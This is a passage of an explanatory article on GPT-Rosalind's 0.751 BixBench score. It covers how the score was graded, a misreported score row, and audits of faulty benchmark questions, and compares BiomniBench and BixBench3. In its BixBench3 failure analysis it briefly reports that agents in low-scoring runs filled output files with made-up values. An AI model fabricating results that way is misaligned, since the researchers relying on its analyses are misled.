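# GPT-Rosalind's scores on BixBench and on OpenAI's internal life sciences tests

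## What OpenAI reported in April 2026

GPT-Rosalind is a series of large language models that OpenAI builds for life sciences research. OpenAI released the first on 16 April 2026 and named it after Rosalind Franklin, the British chemist whose X-ray work helped to reveal the structure of DNA. It is a reasoning model, which means that it works through intermediate steps before answering. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), it uses scientific tools better and has a deeper understanding of chemistry, protein engineering and genomics. Newer models have since joined the series, but the launch scores are only for the first, GPT-Rosalind (April). They include 0.751 on BixBench, a test of bioinformatics, which is the analysis of biological data by computer.

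At launch, OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind only to enterprise customers in the United States that passed a review. They could use it as a research preview in ChatGPT, in OpenAI's coding tool Codex and through its API (the interface by which other software calls a model). Applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in secure environments. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* reported that use during the preview did not count against a customer's existing credits. Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific were among the first customers.

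OpenAI said it limited access to approved customers because of the risk of biological misuse. As a result, only those customers could have rerun the launch tests. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* pointed out that OpenAI has not published the model's weights or any detailed error analysis. Outsiders therefore cannot see which questions the model got wrong or why.

One part of the launch, a free plugin for Codex, was open to everybody. It links a model to more than 50 scientific databases and tools, and also works with OpenAI's ordinary models.

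### Benchmarks, agents and pass@1

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers compare models. Each question usually comes with a reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct. Older benchmarks for language models were mostly quizzes, in which the model read a question and wrote or picked an answer. A quiz covers little of the work in bioinformatics, where answers often have to be computed from data files.

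The models in these tests often work as agents, which are language models that work in steps, running code and using tools before they answer. For example, an agent given a table of gene activity in forty tissue samples and a question about it might open the file, write a short program, hit an error because two columns have the same name, fix the program, run it again and report a number.

To do any of this, the model needs a harness, the software that supplies its files, tools, instructions and limits on time or steps. Its score depends partly on the harness, because having the right statistics packages installed makes the work easier and being cut off after a few steps makes it harder. In the text of its announcement, OpenAI did not describe the harness it used for BixBench or say whether that harness included the new plugin.

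A grader then decides whether the answer counts as correct. The grader can be a simple rule, a program or another language model. OpenAI described two tests after April that used different kinds of grader. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* explains that the company generated the data for one set of genomics problems itself, so it knew the right answers in advance and could check replies against them mechanically. For a broader test of research tasks, outside experts wrote rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points, and OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 applied them to the replies. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, described that arrangement to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*. A mechanical grader is consistent but can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, while a language model can read free text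 but makes errors of its own.

BixBench scores come as pass@1, the share of questions answered correctly when each answer is a single attempt. Take a test of three questions:

1. How many genes differ in activity between the treated and the untreated samples?
2. Which of these bacterial strains carries a given mutation?
3. How strongly do two measurements correlate?

The model tries each question once. Its first and third answers match the reference answers and its second does not, so its pass@1 is 2/3, or about 0.67. The score is the same even if the model might have got the second question right on another try.

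Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so testers often repeat the whole test and average the scores. Suppose a model takes a three-question test five times and answers the first question correctly five times, the second once and the third four times. It gets 10 of 15 answers right, so its average is again 0.67, though it is dependable only on the first question. OpenAI's announcement text does not include the number of runs used to calculate the 0.751 score.

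Allowing more attempts changes what the score measures. If the model had ten tries at each question and the tester kept the best, one lucky correct answer to the second question would raise the score to 3/3. One test reported at launch, on RNA sequences, uses the best of ten submissions, so its figures are not comparable with a pass@1 score.

### The launch figures

OpenAI reported results from BixBench, internal tests in five categories, a second public benchmark called LABBench2, and the RNA test, which it ran with the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. The nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse and the company ScienceMachine published BixBench in early 2025. Some coverage of the launch, such as Knowledge Hub Media's *OpenAI’s GPT-Rosalind*, instead credits Edison Scientific, a company that FutureHouse spun out later that year. LABBench2, by Laurent and colleagues, covers research tasks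 such as finding literature and designing protocols.

| Test | Who made it | Questions public? | Reported result for GPT-Rosalind (April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BixBench (bioinformatics), pass@1 | FutureHouse and ScienceMachine | Yes | 0.751, against 0.732 for GPT-5.4, 0.728 for Grok 4.2, 0.698 for GPT-5.2, 0.611 for GPT-5 and 0.550 for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Internal: chemistry | OpenAI | No | Ahead of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4; one of the two largest gains |
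| Internal: biochemistry and protein understanding | OpenAI | No | Ahead of the same three models |
| Internal: phylogenetics (evolutionary relationships, here from DNA sequences) | OpenAI | No | Ahead of the same three models |
| Internal: experiment design and analysis | OpenAI | No | Ahead of the same three models; one of the two largest gains |
| Internal: tool usage | OpenAI | No | Ahead of the same three models |
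| LABBench2 | Laurent and colleagues | Yes | Ahead of GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks; largest gain on CloningQA, the design of DNA-cloning protocols |
| RNA test: predicting function from sequence | OpenAI with Dyno Therapeutics | No, unpublished sequences | Best of ten submissions above the 95th percentile of human experts (57 past scores) |
| RNA test: generating sequences | OpenAI with Dyno Therapeutics | No, unpublished sequences | Best of ten submissions around the 84th percentile of human experts |

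BixBench is the only row that includes models from other companies, Grok 4.2 from Elon Musk's AI company and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. In the internal tests and on LABBench2, OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind only with its own earlier models. The BixBench result is also the easiest for outsiders to examine, because the questions are public and the score is a simple proportion. That probably explains why most coverage repeated GPT-Rosalind's BixBench score of 0.751.

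The BixBench score of 0.751 cannot be compared with scores on BixBench3, a different test on which models score far lower. Edison Scientific's BixBench3 leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 0.431 and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.248, less than half of what Gemini 3.1 Pro scored in OpenAI's April chart.

### A misreported row

OpenAI put the BixBench scores in a chart but not in the text of its announcement, so most readers saw them secondhand. The Decoder published two versions of the scores in the same article. The chart caption lists all six models, but the body text lists only five and matches two of the scores to the wrong models.

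| Model | Chart caption | Body text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind (April) | 0.751 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.732 | 0.732 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.728 | 0.698 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.698 | absent |
| GPT-5 | 0.611 | 0.728 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.550 | 0.550 |

The caption is almost certainly correct. It lists a score for every model, in descending order, and OpenAI's own models improve with each release, from 0.611 to 0.698 to 0.732. If the body text were right, GPT-5 would score only 0.004 below GPT-5.4, a model several releases newer. Most likely, a transcription error left GPT-5.2 out of the sentence, gave its score to Grok 4.2, and gave Grok's score to GPT-5.

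The wrong row has spread to other sites. In that row, GPT-Rosalind (April) leads the closest model from another company by 0.053, but the gap in the chart is 0.023. The row also shows its lead over GPT-5 as 0.023 instead of 0.140, which hides most of the progress OpenAI's models had made on this test. The lead over GPT-5.4 is 0.019 in both the row and the chart.

### "Among models with published scores"

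OpenAI wrote that GPT-Rosalind achieved "leading performance among models with published scores" on BixBench. This narrow claim excludes models without published BixBench results, however well they might perform.

A commenter in the Hacker News thread *GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* noticed that OpenAI's comparison included the default GPT-5.4 but not GPT-5.4 Pro or any model from its competitor Anthropic. The commenter suspected that OpenAI had chosen carefully which models to include. Anthropic's absence may have a simpler explanation, since the same commenter looked for official BixBench results for Anthropic's models and found none. The omission of GPT-5.4 Pro is harder to explain, because OpenAI owns the model and could have run the test on it.

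Knowledge Hub Media kept the qualifier, but heise online called 0.751 the "highest value among available models". That is a much stronger claim, because many available models had no published score. "Available" is also an odd word for a model that only vetted American companies could use. OpenAI was looser elsewhere in the announcement too, writing that in its evaluations the model "delivers the best performance" on reasoning about molecules, proteins and genes, without naming the models it was compared with.

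GPT-Rosalind's April lead among published BixBench scores had probably ended by June 2026, when LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed GPT-5.5 at 0.805. GPT-5.5 is a general model with no special training for biology. Its score was the only entry on the site's BixBench page, so it is weak evidence for how the two models would compare under the same harness and grader.

### The June model and the missing system card

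OpenAI did not say in the launch text which model GPT-Rosalind (April) was based on, but it compared GPT-Rosalind's scores with those of GPT-5.4. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 (June) is a later model that OpenAI made by training GPT-5.5 further on life sciences data and released on 3 June 2026.

Much of the confusion between the April and June models comes from OpenAI's naming. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, OpenAI's June announcement, mostly calls the successor just "GPT‑Rosalind", including where it reports scores of 27.5% for "GPT‑Rosalind" and 25.1% for GPT-5.5 on a medicinal chemistry test. Someone who reads this alongside an April article is likely to take the two models for one. A GPT-5.5 score reported next to a GPT-Rosalind result is a fairly reliable sign that the result belongs to the June model or a later one. The June announcement did not report a BixBench score, so the score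 of 0.751 should not be attributed to the June model.

OpenAI publishes a system card with most major models, describing the model's training, test results and safeguards, but there seems to be none for the April model. A system card is a natural place to look for details that the launch text omits, such as the test settings or the size of an internal question set. The earliest card for this series appears to be OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), dated 3 June, which doesn't supply these details because it covers a different model and different tests.

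OpenAI opened the program to eligible organizations worldwide with the June release. On 11 September 2026 it ended the research preview and set published prices to take effect on 5 October. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) followed on 30 October. Customers now apply for one of two tiers, which OpenAI describes in its help-site article *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The Research tier, for frontier biological work, includes GPT-6 Rosalind Research and GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research. The Discovery tier, for everyday tasks such as reading literature and analyzing data, runs on the existing Rosalind 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. The April model is in neither tier, so even an approved customer who wanted to check the 0.751 score would first have to find out from OpenAI whether that model is still running.

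## What a BixBench question asks and what its score leaves out

FutureHouse and ScienceMachine built BixBench to test agents on the kind of data analysis that bioinformaticians do every day. They collected finished analyses from working researchers and turned each into a scenario. Each scenario contains a hypothesis, the data files, the original analysis code, a short summary of the result and a verdict on whether the data supported the hypothesis.

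Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues (2025) explain in *Announcing BixBench* that the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted questions from each finished analysis. Human analysts then approved, edited or rejected each draft. The reference answer to a question is therefore usually based on what one researcher found by analyzing the data in one particular way.

At its release in March 2025, BixBench had 53 scenarios and 296 questions, with three to eight per scenario. FutureHouse now lists 205 questions on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, in a version last updated on 1 October 2025. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the AI Scientist*, count 54 scenarios in version 1.5. If OpenAI used the 205-question set, as seems likely for a test reported in April 2026, a score of 0.751 means about 154 correct answers.

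Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in their *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, sorted the 205 questions by field:

| Field | Subject | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Phylogenetics and comparative genomics | How species are related, judged from their DNA | 51 |
| Transcriptomics and differential expression | Which genes are more or less active | 42 |
| Functional genomics and pathway enrichment | What groups of genes do together | 31 |
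| Bioimaging and quantitative phenotyping | Measurements of images and physical traits | 21 |
| Clinical research and biostatistics | Patient data | 18 |
| Genomic variant analysis | Differences in DNA between samples | 16 |
| Epigenomics | Chemical marks that affect gene activity | 12 |
| Four smaller fields | Proteins, single cells, microbes and combined data types | 14 |

More than half of the questions come from the first three fields. Some fashionable areas barely appear. For example, only two questions are on single-cell data and four on proteins, so a BixBench score is almost no evidence of how well a model handles either.

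The first models did badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 17% of the original questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 9%.

### One question, step by step

This example is invented and does not come from BixBench. A laboratory grows six dishes of human liver cells and treats three of them with a drug. It then measures gene activity by RNA sequencing. Cells copy their active genes into RNA. A machine reads fragments of that RNA, and a program counts how many match each gene. A higher count means the gene is more active.

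The agent receives a folder of files and must determine how many genes are differentially expressed between the treated and untreated cells. A gene is differentially expressed if its activity differs between the two groups too much and too consistently for ordinary variation to explain. The reference answer is 412.

1. **Finding the files.** The agent lists the folder and opens the first lines of each file. One file has the counts, with 20,000 rows for genes and six columns for dishes. Another records which dishes received the drug and on which day the laboratory processed each dish.
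2. **Picking a method.** The agent can't just compare averages, because the machine reads more fragments from some dishes than from others and some genes vary a lot anyway. It chooses DESeq2, a widely used program that corrects for the first problem and estimates the second.
3. **Running code.** The agent writes a short script, runs it and gets a table with one row per gene. One gene had 100, 110 and 95 fragments in the untreated dishes and 210, 190 and 220 in the treated ones, which looks like a real effect. Another had 100, 20 and 300 against 250, 40 and 310. Its average rose too, but the two groups overlap so much that chance could easily explain the difference.
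4. **Applying a threshold.** DESeq2 gives each gene a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the drug had no effect on the gene. A cutoff of 0.05 would flag about 1,000 of the 20,000 genes even if the drug did nothing. The agent therefore uses adjusted p-values, which keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged genes below 5%. It also drops genes whose activity changed by less than a factor of two.
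5. **Reporting.** The agent counts the remaining genes and submits one number, 412.

Real questions can need more steps. Weidener and colleagues describe one about two strains, numbered 97 and 99. The agent has to list the genes that are differentially expressed in each strain and report what percentage of the genes on the first list are also on the second.

A second question about the liver cells might be which pathway the drug affects most. A pathway is a group of genes that work together on one job, such as breaking down foreign chemicals. Pathway enrichment analysis checks whether a list of genes contains more members of a pathway than expected by chance. If 60 of the 20,000 genes belong to the pathway for breaking down foreign chemicals, a random list of 412 genes would contain about 1.2 of them on average (412 × 60 / 20,000). If the agent's list contains 15, the pathway is clearly enriched.

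This analysis starts from the list of 412 genes, so any mistake in that list carries over. The agent also has to choose whether to compare the list with all 20,000 genes or only with the 12,000 or so that are active in liver cells, and which of several databases to take its pathways from. These choices can change which pathway ranks first.

Agents do worse on questions with many such choices. Shao and colleagues tested their own system, Bioinfoysis, on all 205 questions. It correctly answered 52 of the 73 questions on differential expression and pathway enrichment (71%) and 117 of the other 132 (89%).

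Mistakes also tend to come in groups, because questions from the same scenario share data. One BixBench scenario, about chemical marks on RNA, has six questions that depend on building the same table correctly. In a comparison that Weidener and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5 got all six wrong and their agent got all six right.

### How BixBench answers become scores

BixBench has three ways of grading a short answer, according to *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) by Phylo, a company that makes AI agents for biology.

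- **Exact match** suits answers such as the name of a gene. The grader compares the submitted text with the reference answer.
- **A range** suits calculated numbers. For the question about liver cells, the grader might accept anything from 400 to 425.
- **A model acting as judge** suits answers that people can phrase in several ways. If the reference answer is "xenobiotic metabolism" and the agent writes "breakdown of foreign chemicals", a language model can recognize that they mean the same thing.

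Whichever method applies, the answer gets one point or none.

Testers combine these methods differently. EnvCommons' *BixBench*, a public third-party version of the test, first checks for an exact match and uses GPT-5 mini to judge the answer only if there is none. It sets the tolerance for numerical answers using the wrong options from the question's multiple-choice version. Weidener and colleagues instead had a language model judge every open answer, so the two versions could grade a borderline answer differently.

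BixBench also has two multiple-choice formats, one with "insufficient information" as an option and one without. The agent still does the analysis and writes an open answer, and a second model picks the option that fits it best. This makes the test easier, because an answer that is slightly off may still be closest to the right option. Weidener and colleagues' agent scored 48.8% on open answers, 55.1% on multiple choice with the "insufficient information" option and 64.4% without it.

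Rodriques and colleagues intended BixBench mainly as an open-answer test, but others do not always use it that way. Mirror Physics, which makes a research agent called Axon, complains in its blog post *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence* that it is "very unclear" which format people are reporting.

### Right answers from wrong analyses

A grader that looks only at the final answer cannot tell how the agent reached it. Here are five agents that might try the illustrative question about liver cells, with invented answers and an accepted range of 400 to 425:

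| What the agent did | Answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Used the original researcher's method | 412 | Correct |
| Used edgeR, another standard program | 437 | Wrong |
| Used DESeq2 and also corrected for the day of processing | 371 | Wrong |
| Mixed up the treated and untreated dishes | 412 | Correct |
| Failed to open the file and guessed | 3,000 | Wrong |

The second and third agents did sound work but got the same mark as the agent that guessed. The third arguably did better work than the original researcher, because dishes processed on different days can differ for reasons unrelated to the drug.

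The fourth agent reversed the direction of every change, so it would tell the laboratory that the drug switches on the genes it actually switches off. It still gets full marks, because the question asks only how many genes changed, and reversing the direction doesn't affect that number.

When Phylo looked into wrong answers on BixBench itself, it found similar mistakes, with agents confusing genes whose activity had risen with genes whose activity had fallen. This confusion produces a wrong answer when the question is about direction, but it doesn't change the total.

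The problem of processing days is known as a batch effect, and it has affected a real BixBench question too. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of errors in benchmarks for agents, reports that the question's reference answer was wrong partly because the original analysis had not corrected for batches. Until experts revised the answer, an agent that also skipped this correction was more likely to earn the point than one that did the analysis properly.

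Mirror Physics describes two questions that its agent, Axon, got wrong despite a sound analysis. Both were about how essential certain genes are to the survival of cells. In the data, a more negative number means that cells depend more on the gene, so Axon treated the genes with the most negative numbers as the most essential. The reference answers used the opposite convention. After Mirror Physics clarified the wording, Axon got both questions right. Mirror Physics has an interest in excusing Axon's errors, but this case is easy to check. Enough questions had problems of this kind that Phylo made a corrected subset, BixBench-Verified-50.

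Grading only final answers takes little effort, gives a clear number, and leaves agents free to choose their own methods. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) credits BixBench with that last advantage, but also points out that the reference answers come from individual scientists, whose subjective choices may have shaped them. In practice, an agent can use any method, but its result has to agree with one particular scientist's.

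Anthropic's solution was to keep grading final answers but change the questions. Its benchmark, BioMysteryBench, has 99 questions whose answers come from facts about the experiment. One example asks which gene the researchers had disabled in a set of samples. The researchers know the answer because they disabled the gene themselves, so no choice of statistical method can change it. But many questions biologists care about, such as which pathway a drug affects most, have no answer of this kind.

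If sound analyses often fail, human experts should lose points too, and some evidence suggests they do. Edison Scientific's *Introducing Edison Analysis* reports that the company gave a selection of BixBench scenarios to a panel of bioinformatics experts. The company's agent, which scored 46% on the whole benchmark, nearly matched the experts' average on that selection. The announcement's text does not include the experts' score, but it was probably well below 100%, so it would be a mistake to read 0.751 as three quarters of the way to a competent human's score.

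Rejecting sound work lowers a score, and accepting flawed work raises it. The first error is probably more common on open-answer questions, because many defensible analyses would give a different number from the expected one and few flawed analyses would match it. If so, GPT-Rosalind (April) did acceptable work on somewhat more than 75.1% of the questions. The second error is more dangerous for a laboratory, though, because nobody has a reason to check an analysis when its result looks right.

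### BiomniBench grades the steps

Phylo's alternative benchmark, BiomniBench, grades the whole analysis using the agent's trace, which is the record of what the agent did at each step. Phylo built the tasks from published papers with the help of experts, including some of the papers' first authors.

The rubric has five parts:

- **Data handling:** for example, whether the agent loaded all the files, matched patients correctly and kept one row per patient.
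- **Choice of method:** whether the statistical test suits the data.
- **Statistical rigor:** whether the agent applied thresholds properly and corrected for running many tests.
- **Sources:** whether the agent supported its choices with credible references.
- **Reasoning:** whether the conclusions follow from the results, without claiming that one thing causes another when the data show only that they occur together.

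Under such a rubric, the agent that used edgeR on the liver cells would get most of the points, and the agent that mixed up the dishes would lose many.

In February 2026 Phylo published preliminary results from testing several agents and two groups of human scientists on 15 data-analysis tasks. The senior group came from large pharmaceutical companies and had at least five years of experience, while the junior group had about three.

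| Who did the tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Senior pharmaceutical scientists | 68.5 |
| Biomni Lab | 65.0 |
| Edison Analysis | 52.7 |
| Agent with GPT-5.2 | 51.4 |
| Junior scientists | 48.5 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.8 |

Phylo chose the tasks, wrote the rubric and sells Biomni Lab, the agent that ranked first among the AI systems. The result could still be right, but a company that builds both an agent and a rubric is likely to put the same ideas about good work into both. The rubric's section on sources may also favor agents in general. An agent can easily attach references to every decision, while an experienced scientist may choose the right test from memory and not think to cite anything.

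With only 15 tasks, small gaps mean little. The 3.5-point gap between Biomni Lab and the senior scientists and the 2.9-point gap between the GPT-5.2 agent and the junior scientists could easily disappear on another 15 tasks. Phylo describes these numbers as early and expects them to change.

Phylo published these results two months before GPT-Rosalind's launch, so they include no score for it. They are still relevant to it because they suggest that a general OpenAI model from before April 2026 could do analyses roughly as good as a junior scientist's, judged step by step.

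### BixBench3 covers whole studies

Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, August 2026) makes the tasks much longer and grades the files that an agent produces along the way. It uses 20 published studies. For each study, the agent receives the raw data, a research objective and instructions on which methods to use. It then has up to 24 hours to produce between 4 and 14 output files, for a total of 138 across all the studies.

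| | BixBench | BixBench3 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 205 questions | 138 outputs from 20 studies |
| Data | About 6 GB in total | 67 GB per study on average |
| Method | Often left to the agent | Specified in the task |
| What the grader checks | One short answer | Whole data files |

One task comes from a study of worms that lack a gene called *tcer-1*. The agent gets raw sequencing data from normal worms and two mutant strains. It must clean the data, match the fragments to genes, find the genes that differ in each mutant, do the same for a second type of RNA and then combine the two analyses. The instructions specify program versions and settings. The agent must produce 14 outputs, several of which are each equivalent to the whole liver-cell question above.

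#### How the outputs are checked

The grader compares each output with the corresponding file from the published study. For a typical table, it checks whether the rows are right, whether the columns are right and whether the numbers agree. It multiplies the three results to get a score between 0 and 1.

For rows and columns, the grader uses a measure called F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's entries that belong) with recall (the share of the published entries that the agent found):

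F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the published table and the agent's table each have 100 genes, and 90 of them match. Precision and recall are both 0.9, so F1 is 0.9. If all the columns match and the agreement between the numbers is 0.95, the output scores 0.9 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.855.

Lin's concordance correlation coefficient measures agreement between numbers and is stricter than ordinary correlation. If every value in the agent's table were twice the published value, the ordinary correlation would be a perfect 1, but Lin's coefficient would be below 0.8. Other measures cover genome positions and labels such as cell types.

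An output passes if it scores at least 0.80, and a model's score on a task is the share of its outputs that pass. To choose the pass mark, Koch and colleagues asked experts to rate how well 25 outputs from one model preserved the biological meaning of the originals. The outputs rated mostly accurate or better scored 0.80 on average. Some of these presumably scored below 0.80 and would fail, so the BixBench3 scores may be slightly too low.

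Graders can also penalize format errors heavily. Claude Opus 5 changed the required column names in one task, and the grader treated those columns as missing. The model also made format errors in two other tasks and came seventh of 13 models. Without those three tasks, it would have come second, almost level with the leader.

#### Scores and failures

Koch and colleagues tested 13 models, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 0.48. Edison Scientific has since added newer models to its leaderboard. The table shows some of the 20 models now listed there.

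| Model | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.523 | $59.27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (with fallback) | 0.515 | $65.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.502 | $42.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.492 | $44.23 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.488 | $64.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.480 | $33.88 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.470 | $15.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.431 | $25.17 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.406 | $41.17 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.364 | $8.47 |
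| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 0.248 | $129.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.153 | $88.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.015 | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.000 | $0.35 |

The first several models scored close together, and with only 20 tasks their order could easily change. The gap between them and the lowest-scoring models is real. Spending more did not reliably raise scores, since the most expensive model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored less than half as much as the best.

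To find out why runs failed, Koch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read the record of each run and tag the problems from a fixed list. Two problems stood out in the worst quarter of runs, where each was about twice as common as in runs overall. Some agents stopped before writing all the outputs, and others kept retrying a failing command without working out what was wrong. Among the 65 best runs, only one stopped early and none got stuck retrying a command.

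In low-scoring runs, agents also more often failed to get software working, left out part of the data or filled output files with made-up values. They chose the wrong settings for a method less often, probably because they had to get some way into an analysis before they could make that mistake. So in the weakest runs, agents mostly failed at managing a long computing job, before their knowledge of biology mattered much.

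Models scored much lower on studies with more data, averaging 0.37 on those with less than 50 GB of raw data and 0.10 on those with more than 100 GB. Koch (2026) writes in *BixBench3*, a summary for Edison Scientific's website, that performance generally declined further along the analysis, but the full paper shows a less consistent pattern. Outputs one step from the raw data passed 30% of the time, those two steps away 44%, and those three or more steps away 24%.

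### What the gap means for 0.751

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models with scores on both tests, score about half as high on BixBench3 as on BixBench. The harnesses and graders differ, so the ratio has no precise meaning.

One possible explanation is that errors accumulate across steps. Koch and colleagues compare the individual steps in BixBench3 to whole BixBench tasks. If a model got each step right 75% of the time, independently of the others, it would get three steps right only 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). That is close to what good models score on BixBench3.

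The match is partly a coincidence. Outputs one step from the raw data pass less often than those two steps away, but they would pass most often if accumulated errors were the only problem. Handling the raw data seems to be a separate obstacle. BixBench hardly tests it because its scenarios contain so little data. The average BixBench3 study has more than ten times as much as all of them combined.

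A score of 0.751 is therefore evidence that GPT-Rosalind (April) could answer most bounded questions about manageable data files as the original researcher did, but not that a laboratory could hand the model three quarters of its data analysis. Neither GPT-Rosalind nor the full version of GPT-5.4 is on the BixBench3 leaderboard. GPT-5.5, which has a higher reported BixBench score, reproduced fewer than half of the BixBench3 outputs, so GPT-Rosalind (April) would probably have done no better.

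## Why the same model can score 38 or 70 percent on BixBench

GPT-5.2 scored 69.8% on BixBench in OpenAI's April chart, according to The Decoder's caption. Two months earlier, Phylo had tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 on the full benchmark and measured 38.5%. On 205 questions, the difference is about 64 correct answers, sixteen times the four-answer gap between GPT-Rosalind (April) and GPT-5.4.

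GPT-5 also has a higher score in OpenAI's chart (61.1%) than in an earlier outside measurement that Weidener and colleagues cite (22.9%). Two gaps of more than 30 points in the same direction are unlikely to be an accident, so OpenAI's way of running the test probably produces higher scores than outside groups get.

Both GPT-5.2 figures could be correct, because "BixBench" can mean several different tests. OpenAI did not state the question set, answer format, harness or grader in its launch text, so each possible cause of the gap has to be judged by how much it has changed scores elsewhere.

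### The question set

Phylo almost certainly used the current set of 205 questions. Its four scores on the full benchmark correspond to 107, 87, 81 and 79 correct answers out of 205, and no whole number of correct answers out of the original 296 gives its top score of 52.2%.

Some of OpenAI's scores do not correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 205. GPT-5.2's 0.698 is 143 correct answers, but Grok 4.2's 0.728 would be 149.2, and the scores for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also give fractions. OpenAI therefore either averaged several runs or used a different number of questions. Averages of three runs over 205 questions would fit all six scores, but so would many other combinations of runs and questions.

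Leaving out questions could raise a score, but hardly by this much. For 79 correct answers to give a score of 0.698, OpenAI would have had to drop about 92 of the 205 questions, and Phylo's agent would have had to miss all 92.

### Faulty questions

Phylo thought its own results looked too low. Even the best agent missed nearly half the questions, yet users told the company that such agents helped them in their daily work. When Phylo examined the wrong answers, it found three kinds of failure:

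- **Missing biological knowledge.** Besides mixing up rising and falling gene activity, agents misread the direction of scores for how essential a gene is.
- **Ambiguous questions.** Some questions asked about "benign" samples without saying whether to include those classed as "likely benign". If 40 of 100 samples were benign and another 25 likely benign, the answer could be 40% or 65%. Others asked for a pathway enrichment analysis without saying which of two standard methods to use. One method starts from a list of genes that passed a cutoff, and the other ranks all the genes and has no cutoff.
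- **Wrong reference answers.** In some cases the original analyst had run DESeq2, which needs raw counts, on data that were already normalized, meaning already adjusted for differences between samples. Other analysts had removed samples without saying why, or used a different file from the one named in the question.

Only missing knowledge is the agent's fault.

A later audit, the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, supports Phylo's diagnosis. Shao and colleagues reviewed all 205 questions and revised 67 of them, about a third. In one scenario about bird DNA, the zebra finch and the jackdaw have identical files of chromosome lengths, so an agent can follow the instructions perfectly and still combine data from two species. In another, the question is about how severe patients' COVID-19 was, but the original analysis took the worst value from all their recorded medical events, including reactions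 at the site of an injection.

Some faults in the benchmark appear only over time, because the databases that assign genes to pathways and the programs that search them change between versions. Shao and colleagues found reference answers that an agent can reproduce only with a particular old version installed.

#### BixBench-Verified-50

Phylo responded by making BixBench-Verified-50. Phylo sampled questions from the full benchmark, removed some of the problematic ones, and worked with domain experts to rewrite or correct others. It did not spell out some details that it thought a competent expert could fill in. The 50 questions come from 33 datasets, according to the benchmark's dataset page.

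Phylo then tested the same four agents again:

| Agent | Full benchmark | BixBench-Verified-50 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% | 1.70 |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | 1.84 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 65.3% | 1.65 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK with GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 61.3% | 1.59 |

The OpenAI Agents SDK is OpenAI's toolkit for building agents.

Phylo concluded that problems with the benchmark had caused a meaningful part of the failures on the full set. That is probably true, but we can't tell from the table how large a part, because Phylo both corrected questions and chose which ones to keep.

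Selecting which questions to keep can raise a score even if no question is corrected. Suppose an agent correctly answers 80% of simple questions and 40% of complicated ones. It scores 60% on a test with equal numbers of each. Complicated questions are harder to verify, so a reviewer might drop more of them and keep 35 simple questions and 15 complicated ones. The agent would then get 28 + 6 = 34 of 50 right, or 68%.

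The size of the gains suggests something like this happened. If agents had always got faulty questions wrong, and the 50 were otherwise typical, the ratios in the table would mean that 37% to 46% of the full benchmark was impossible to answer correctly. No agent could then score much above 63%. But Shao and colleagues' system, Bioinfoysis, scored 82.4% on the original 205 questions. Either the 50 questions are easier than average, or an agent can often match the reference answer to a faulty question by following the right conventions, or both.

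Testing the agents on the original versions of the same 50 questions would separate the two effects. The difference in score between the full benchmark and the 50 originals would come from selection, and the difference between the originals and the revised versions would come from correction. Phylo published a list of its revisions, so anyone with an agent could run this test.

Some faults remained after the review. One question about bacteria comes with a file of DNA differences generated with the wrong setting, for organisms with two copies of each chromosome instead of one. Mirror Physics calculated the answer from that file by hand and got the same result as its agent, Axon, even though the benchmark counts that result as wrong. When Mirror Physics changed the question to tell Axon to ignore the file, Axon got the reference answer.

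Faulty questions explain why scores on the full benchmark are generally low, but they explain the gap between Phylo's and OpenAI's scores less well. If both used the same questions, the faults affected both scores. If OpenAI used a corrected set, GPT-5.2 should have scored roughly the 61.3% it got on Phylo's corrected set, but it scored 69.8% in OpenAI's test.

### The answer format

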